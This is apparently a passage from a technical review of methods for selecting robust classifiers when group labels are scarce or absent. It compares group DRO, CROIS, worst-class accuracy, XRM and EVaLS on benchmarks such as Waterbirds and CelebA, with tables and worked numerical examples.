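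CROIS always keeps half of its labels for selection. At 5% on Waterbirds, that leaves about 30 images, with three or four in each waterbird group, so the accuracy measured on either of those groups has a standard error of nearly 20 points. It is hardly possible to separate good models from bad ones with such a noisy score, so the 87.8% suggests that most of the candidates were already good. This would fit the aim of Nguyen and colleagues, who designed CROIS to need little hyperparameter search. They used default settings with the full validation set but had to tune the method further for the smaller ones. That tuning takes little compute because it only retrains one layer.

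### Labels from the training set

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues refitted the last layer on a labelled part of the training set and kept the whole validation set for selection. With 30% of the training labels, worst-group accuracy was 89.6% on Waterbirds and 90.6% on CelebA. The labelled part has to be separate from the data that trained the network. When they refitted on images the network had seen and largely memorized, worst-group accuracy was only 75.2% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on CelebA.

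The CROIS paper describes its results as matching or beating group DRO with roughly 30% of the training group labels. On CelebA, that is about 49,000 group labels for training and another 19,867 for selection. On Waterbirds, the paper compares CROIS with a group DRO score of 86.0% from the original fixed settings, but group DRO reached 91.4% in the original search.

CROIS scored 83.5% on Waterbirds with 10% of the training labels, or about 480 images, but 88.2% with only 120 validation labels, half of them used for refitting. Both refitting sets contain only six or seven waterbirds on land, so the total number of labels is again not very informative. Nguyen and colleagues omitted Waterbirds at 5% because their sample had no examples of the rarest group.

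Limiting which parameters group DRO can change helps more when labels are scarcer. With 30% of the training labels, applying group DRO to only the last layer gave 90.2% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. Applying it to the full network gave 79.8% and 78.3%, even after a search over regularization strengths. The gap was 2.9 points on MultiNLI and zero on CivilComments.

Training on scarce group labels does not remove the need for them in model selection. In the search by Idrissi and colleagues, using group labels for the whole training set but selecting the model by average accuracy gave lower worst-group accuracy than using group labels for the validation set alone. PG-DRO and CROIS avoid that problem by using group labels for both training and selection. Nobody has yet fixed the number of labels and varied how they are split between the two, which is the experiment a project with a small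 annotation budget would need.

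## Selecting models without group labels

Validation examples without group labels still have class labels, and selecting a model with a rule that uses only class labels can work much better than selecting by average accuracy. *Change is Hard* compared 14 such rules for deciding when to stop training. A rule's loss is how far the test worst-group accuracy at its chosen epoch falls below the best at any epoch.

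On the six datasets in the main comparison, stopping by worst-class accuracy loses 1.8 points on average, while stopping by overall accuracy loses 15.0. Over all 12 datasets in the appendix, the losses are 2.4 and 10.2 points. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the class accuracies, is second best, losing 3.4 points.

| Dataset | Largest minus smallest class, % of data | Loss, worst-class accuracy | Loss, overall accuracy | Difference |
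|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | 97 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| MIMICNotes | 81 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| CheXpert | 80 | 0.4 | 30.9 | 30.5 |
| CelebA | 70 | 5.0 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
| CivilComments | 65 | 3.2 | 13.7 | 10.5 |
| Waterbirds | 54 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 20 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| MetaShift | 13 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| NICO++ | 3 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| MultiNLI | 0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

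*Losses in percentage points of test worst-group accuracy. The table omits two datasets that have no attribute labels.*

Worst-class accuracy has a large advantage over overall accuracy only where the classes differ in size. Its lead averages 13.7 points on the six datasets where they do and about 2 on the other four. CXRMultisite is the exception among the six. Its pneumonia class is tiny, but 90% of those patients come from one hospital, so accuracy on the class is a poor measure of accuracy on pneumonia patients from the other hospital.

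These losses partly overstate the effect of lacking group labels, because the best epoch's test accuracy is partly due to chance, and even selection with true validation groups would fall short of it. But they may also understate the effect, since the rules were used to choose only the stopping epoch and not the hyperparameters. Individual models also vary widely around these averages. On CelebA, the standard deviation of the loss is 6.3 points, so some models probably lost more than 10.

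### Why worst-class accuracy works, and where it fails

An invented example with roughly CelebA's proportions shows why the rule works there.

| | Share of images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 85.0 | 98 | 93 |
| Blond women | 14.1 | 80 | 93 |
| Blond men | 0.9 | 40 | 80 |
| Overall accuracy | | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| Accuracy on the blond class | | 77.6 | 92.2 |

*All values in percent.*

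Selecting by overall accuracy picks model A, while selecting by worst-class accuracy picks model B, which is twice as accurate on blond men. Blond men contribute little to this choice because they make up only 6% of the blond class. Their 40-point improvement raises the class's accuracy by 2.4 points, and the improvement on blond women adds another 12.2. Selecting by worst-class accuracy works here because model B predicts "blond" more readily, which helps both groups. It would not detect a model that improved only on blond men.

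This link can disappear when the classes are balanced. Suppose two classes are equally large, and 95% of the validation images in each have the usual background. Model C depends on the background and gets 99% of the usual images right but only 40% of the unusual ones. Model D gets 95% and 85% right, respectively. Accuracy in each class is then 96.1% for model C and 94.5% for model D. Worst-class accuracy equals overall accuracy, so both rules select model C, although its worst-group accuracy is 45 points lower than model D's.

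Some real results fit this pattern. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) tried ten ERM settings on each of seven datasets and selected both the setting and the stopping point. Selecting by worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy did not lower ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and lowered it by only 0.8 points on CelebA. The loss was 4.1 points on MultiNLI and 5.6 on MetaShift, which both have roughly even classes. The largest loss, 6.8 points, was on CivilComments, even though its classes are uneven. One possible reason is that its worst group sometimes lies in the larger, non-toxic class.

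### Estimated groups can be quite inaccurate

The main alternative is to estimate which group each validation example belongs to, then select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst estimated group. The estimated groups only have to rank the models correctly, which is easier than labelling every example correctly.

In the balanced example, suppose a share $q$ of an estimated group really has the unusual background and the rest are ordinary images of the same class. The accuracy on that group, in percent, is

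$$\text{model C: } 99 - 59q, \qquad \text{model D: } 95 - 10q.$$

Model D scores higher once $q$ exceeds $4/49$, or about 8%. Unusual images make up 5% of the whole class, so even a crude method that raises their share to 10% would select the right model. If the two models differed less on the unusual images, the estimated group would need a higher share of them. Real estimated groups also contain examples that are difficult for other reasons, and a model can score well on those without being robust.

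### Using the mistakes of a biased model

Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang, in *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*, train several models meant to rely on the spurious attribute and use their mistakes as group labels. Each model trains for one epoch, with hyperparameters that maximize average validation accuracy. The validation examples a model misclassifies form its estimated minority group.

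They then train the robust models, either with group DRO or by giving the estimated minority examples more weight. For each candidate, they calculate worst-group accuracy under the labels from each of the $K$ biased models and average the results:

$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{worst-group accuracy of } f \text{ under the labels from biased model } k.$$

An example that all $K$ models get wrong counts as a minority example in every term, so consistent mistakes affect the score more than accidental ones. Bardenhagen and colleagues found that the score correlated well with true worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on a dataset of coloured digits. They describe the models it selected as much better than ERM and similar to those selected with true group labels.

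This method assumes that a network learns the spurious attribute within one epoch and that the examples it misclassifies are mostly minority examples. One epoch is much more training on CelebA than on Waterbirds, because CelebA has 34 times as many training images. Choosing a biased model by average accuracy also works well only if most validation examples follow the spurious correlation, which is not the case on Waterbirds.

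A later experiment shows that a model's mistakes can be a poor substitute for group labels. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation without Group Annotation*, divided the validation data into examples that a fully trained ERM model got right and wrong. Selecting by the worst resulting group gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.1% on Waterbirds but only 48.4% on CelebA, one point above ERM. They suggest that many mistakes on CelebA come from wrong labels or corrupted images. They did not test the one-epoch procedure, but wrong labels would affect it too.

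### XRM: mistakes on examples the network has not seen

Cross-risk minimization (XRM), from Pezeshki and colleagues, does not use a network's errors on its own training examples, because a network can memorize a rare example and classify it correctly without learning anything general.

1. XRM splits the training data at random into two halves and trains one of two "twin" networks on each half.
2. During training, each example also gets a prediction from the twin that does not train on it. If this prediction is confident and wrong, XRM often replaces the example's label with it. With $c$ classes and a predicted probability $p$, the chance of replacement is $(p - 1/c)\,c/(c-1)$. For two classes, a 60% prediction replaces the label with a probability of 20%, and a 90% prediction with a probability of 80%.
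3. The researcher repeats this with different hyperparameters and keeps the pair of twins with the most changed labels at the end of training.
4. Any training or validation example that at least one twin gets wrong goes into one environment, and all others go into a second. Combining the environments with the classes gives the groups for group DRO and for model selection.

Replacing the labels makes the twins rely increasingly on whatever caused their early mistakes. On Waterbirds, almost all the changed labels were on examples from the two minority groups, and the number of changes closely tracked the worst-group accuracy that group DRO later reached. That accuracy was 87.3% for the twins with the most changes, and neighbouring settings gave similar results.

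| Dataset | ERM: classes | ERM: true groups | ERM: XRM groups | Group DRO: classes | Group DRO: true groups | Group DRO: XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 54.3 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.0 | 69.1 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| MetaShift | 64.2 | 69.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
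| ImageNetBG | 78.4 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Coloured digits | 10.0 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |
| Mean | 58.3 | 60.8 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 70.1 | 78.1 |

*Test worst-group accuracy in percent. For ERM, the groups affect only model selection. For group DRO, they affect both training and selection.*

The ERM columns show the effect of selection alone. Selecting with XRM groups recovers 1.8 of the 2.5 points between worst-class and true worst-group selection, but on CivilComments it does worse than selecting with classes. Ten settings may have been too few to test the rule. Even with true groups, ERM reached only 55.1% on CelebA, compared with 79.7% when Idrissi and colleagues searched 50 settings, so the ten may have produced no good model to select.

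With group DRO, XRM groups beat the human labels by 8 points on average, entirely because of the coloured digits. The human labels in that dataset record which of two batches an image came from, and colour matches the class in 80% of one batch and 90% of the other. These labels therefore don't separate images with misleading colours from those with helpful ones, whereas XRM does. On the other six datasets, the mean is 80.1% with human labels and 79.5% with XRM. So group DRO can work almost as well without human group labels, although these columns don't separate the effect of training from that of selection.

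In the true-group columns, group DRO leads ERM by 20.1 points on Waterbirds and 33.2 on CelebA, but by only 1.4 on MultiNLI, and it trails by 0.2 on CivilComments. Idrissi and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with larger leads on the two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The small search used for these columns probably explains ERM's low scores on the image datasets. On the text datasets, ERM scores higher here than in Idrissi and colleagues' search, which weakens the evidence that more tuning could not close the gaps they found there. However, group DRO's MultiNLI score varied by 4.8 points between runs and was well below the 78.0% it reached in their search.

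XRM's lead is also smaller than its paper suggests. Pezeshki and colleagues report 80.4% for XRM over the four standard datasets and name JTT, at 58.9%, as the next-best method without group labels. But their table lists BAM, which also amplifies a network's bias, at 79.8%. The JTT scores match those in *Change is Hard* for models selected by worst-class accuracy.

### What the data cannot reveal

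XRM treats the feature that a network learns fastest as the spurious one, and Pezeshki and colleagues built a test in which this assumption is sometimes wrong. In two versions of the coloured digits, shape matches the class in 75% of the training images and colour in 85%. Once the training environments are pooled, the two versions differ only in which feature remains reliable at test time.

| Reliable feature | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Using only the reliable feature |
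|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, slower to learn | 37 | 71 | 75 |
| Colour, faster to learn | 85 | 57 | 85 |

*Test accuracy in percent.*

XRM gains 34 points in one case and loses 28 in the other. No selection rule that uses only the pooled images and class labels can avoid this problem, because it would give the same result in both cases. Group labels record someone's decision about which feature the classifier should ignore, and a method without them has to assume the answer.

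The assumption can also fail when labels are wrong. Like XRM, CrossSplit trains two networks on separate halves of the data, but it treats a confident mistake on an unseen example as evidence that the label is wrong. If many labels are wrong, XRM could therefore form a group of mislabelled examples, and selecting by accuracy on that group would favour models that reproduce the wrong labels.

### EVaLS: estimated groups for selection only

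Ghaznavi and colleagues provide the clearest test of selection by estimated groups, because they compare it with selection by true groups while keeping training the same. Their method, EVaLS, starts from a finished ERM network and randomly splits the validation set in two. It refits the last layer on one part, using the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss in each class. High-loss examples are more often from the minority group, so this sample is more balanced than the data as a whole. EVaLS uses the other part to choose $k$ and the regularization strength.

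EIIL divides this second part into two environments. It gives each example $i$ a weight $q_i$ for belonging to an environment and adjusts the weights to maximize

$$\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i), y_i\big)\right| \quad\text{at } w = 1,$$

where $\Phi(x_i)$ is the ERM model's output and $w$ rescales it. If the background usually matches the class, the model's confident outputs are right and scaling them up lowers the loss. If it usually doesn't match, scaling them down does. Maximizing the derivative therefore tends to separate the two kinds of example. Ghaznavi and colleagues then split each environment by class and keep the setting with the highest accuracy on the worst resulting group.

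They also used these estimated groups to select models for DFR and AFR. AFR refits the last layer with more weight on examples where the ERM model gave the correct class a low probability.

| Method | Waterbirds, true groups | Waterbirds, estimated groups | CelebA, true groups | CelebA, estimated groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVaLS | 89.4 | 88.4 | 84.6 | 85.3 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 92.2 | 88.3 | 85.6 |
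| AFR | 90.4 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 72.5 |

*Test worst-group accuracy in percent, by the groups used for selection. DFR also uses true groups for refitting.*

Replacing the true groups with estimated ones lowers EVaLS's worst-group accuracy by 1.0 point on Waterbirds and raises it by 0.7 on CelebA, both within the variation between runs. On UrbanCars, it falls by 1.4 points. AFR's falls by 7.8 and 9.5 points with the same kind of estimated groups, but its scores with true groups come from an earlier paper, so differences in implementation may contribute to the drops. Still, a selection rule that works for one method may work much less well for another, and nobody has tested this one on group DRO trained with true groups.

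The estimated groups are far from accurate. Among blond people in CelebA, the share of men differs by 14 percentage points between the two environments, so men make up at least 14% of one environment, compared with 6% of the class as a whole. As in the calculation above, a modest increase like this can be enough to rank models correctly.

On the text datasets, the environments hardly differ. The minority group's share differs between them by 0.8 points for the smaller class of CivilComments and by 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the MultiNLI classes. Ghaznavi and colleagues explain that the attribute does not predict the class strongly enough there to have a detectable effect on the model's outputs, and they treat both datasets as outside the method's scope. In earlier comparisons, group DRO had its clearest advantage over group balancing on MultiNLI, so label-free selection with EVaLS is unavailable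 on a dataset where it would be especially informative.

Selecting models with true group labels can work worse than selecting them with estimated groups if the labels omit a spurious attribute. Ghaznavi and colleagues made a dataset with two spurious attributes and provided labels for only one. When they used the labelled attribute to select EVaLS models, worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, 63.6% or 48.5%, depending on how strongly the unlabelled attribute correlated with the class. With estimated groups, it was 73.0%, 67.1% and 51.2% in the same settings. Each difference is about 3 points, which is comparable to the variation between runs, but all three favour the estimated groups.

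### Groups from features instead of mistakes

Groups can also be inferred from a network's features, without using its mistakes. In one variant of EVaLS, Ghaznavi and colleagues put a randomly initialized classifier on top of the ERM features and divided the examples by whether it got them right. Selecting models with these groups gave 88.7% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on UrbanCars, about the same as with EIIL. On CelebA it gave 78.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. The result can depend heavily on the random initialization, and a user without group labels has no direct way to recognize a bad one.

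CoBalT also infers groups from clusters of image regions rather than from the classifier's mistakes. The clusters must include the attribute that misleads the classifier, and they are more likely to include a visible object or background than something subtle.

In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) extract bias information from a network pretrained without labels and use it in both the training loss and the validation score. They report results that match or beat methods that use group-labelled validation data. The approach requires the pretrained network to represent the relevant attribute clearly.

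They also found that existing methods failed to improve on ERM when some combinations of attribute values were missing from the training data. Estimated groups can't solve this problem for model selection if the validation data come from the same source, because a missing combination then has no validation examples and its accuracy can't affect which model is selected.

### Group information in results without group labels

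A method whose algorithm never uses group labels can still benefit from them indirectly. The simplest case is Waterbirds, whose validation set splits each class evenly between backgrounds. In the balanced example above, such a split would lower each class's accuracy to 69.5% under model C and leave it at 90.0% under model D, so even average accuracy would select D, the better model. On Waterbirds itself, a 40-point change in accuracy on waterbirds on land changes accuracy on all waterbirds by 20 points in the validation set, but would change it by only 2 points at the training proportions. The small loss from worst-class selection on Waterbirds is therefore poor evidence that the rule would work on a random validation sample.

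EVaLS benefits twice from this set, because it also trains on part of it. If the set is split evenly, the part used for refitting contains about 133 waterbirds, roughly half of them on land. The largest $k$ in the search is 60, which would select 120 of the 133. The refitted layer would then learn from nearly balanced backgrounds even if loss were unrelated to group. This makes the 88.4% on Waterbirds less convincing than the 85.3% on CelebA, where the validation set keeps its natural proportions. Pezeshki and colleagues also removed the spurious correlation from the validation data in an extra experiment on composite images. XRM groups gave 86.7% and 68.8% on the experiment's two versions, close to the 85.3% and 69.4% with true groups.

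Search ranges can contain group information too. Ghaznavi and colleagues searched values of $k$ from 20 to 60 on Waterbirds and from 50 to 300 on CelebA. The best and worst settings within their ranges differ by about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars. Subtracting these differences from the scores with true groups leaves about 79%, 69% and 59%, compared with 66%, 47% and 19% for ERM. Even the worst setting in the range would therefore probably beat ERM by a wide margin. Most of EVaLS's gain comes from the refitting and the choice of ranges, and the rest depends on the selection rule. For Waterbirds and CelebA, EVaLS also starts from ERM networks that the developers of DFR trained and published.

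Researchers also use true group labels when they design the rules. Pezeshki and colleagues support the count of changed labels by showing that it tracks true worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and Bardenhagen and colleagues support their score in a similar way. *Change is Hard* identified worst-class accuracy as the best of 14 rules by comparing test worst-group accuracies. In the EVaLS experiments, dividing CelebA by an ERM model's mistakes fails while EIIL works, but researchers could only find this out with true group labels. The measurement that excludes CivilComments and MultiNLI also requires knowing which examples belong to the minority group.

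Researchers also still commonly use group labels for validation. Park and colleagues used them to tune their baselines in 2025, and *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* did the same in 2026 wherever true groups existed.

### Is it legitimate to develop these methods with group labels?

Using group labels to develop a selection rule that does not need them is defensible. Researchers have to measure worst-group accuracy somewhere to find out whether such a rule works, and benchmark datasets exist for this purpose. Once researchers have fixed the rule, a hospital or company can apply it to its own data without annotating groups.

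This defence is strongest for worst-class accuracy, which has no settings of its own and has been tested on many kinds of data. It also works fairly well for XRM, since users can choose its hyperparameters on a new dataset from the count of changed labels. It is weaker for a method whose search ranges differ between benchmarks, because a user with new data doesn't know which range to copy. A convincing test would fix the whole procedure, including the ranges, and apply it to datasets that weren't used to develop it, with validation sets in their natural proportions.
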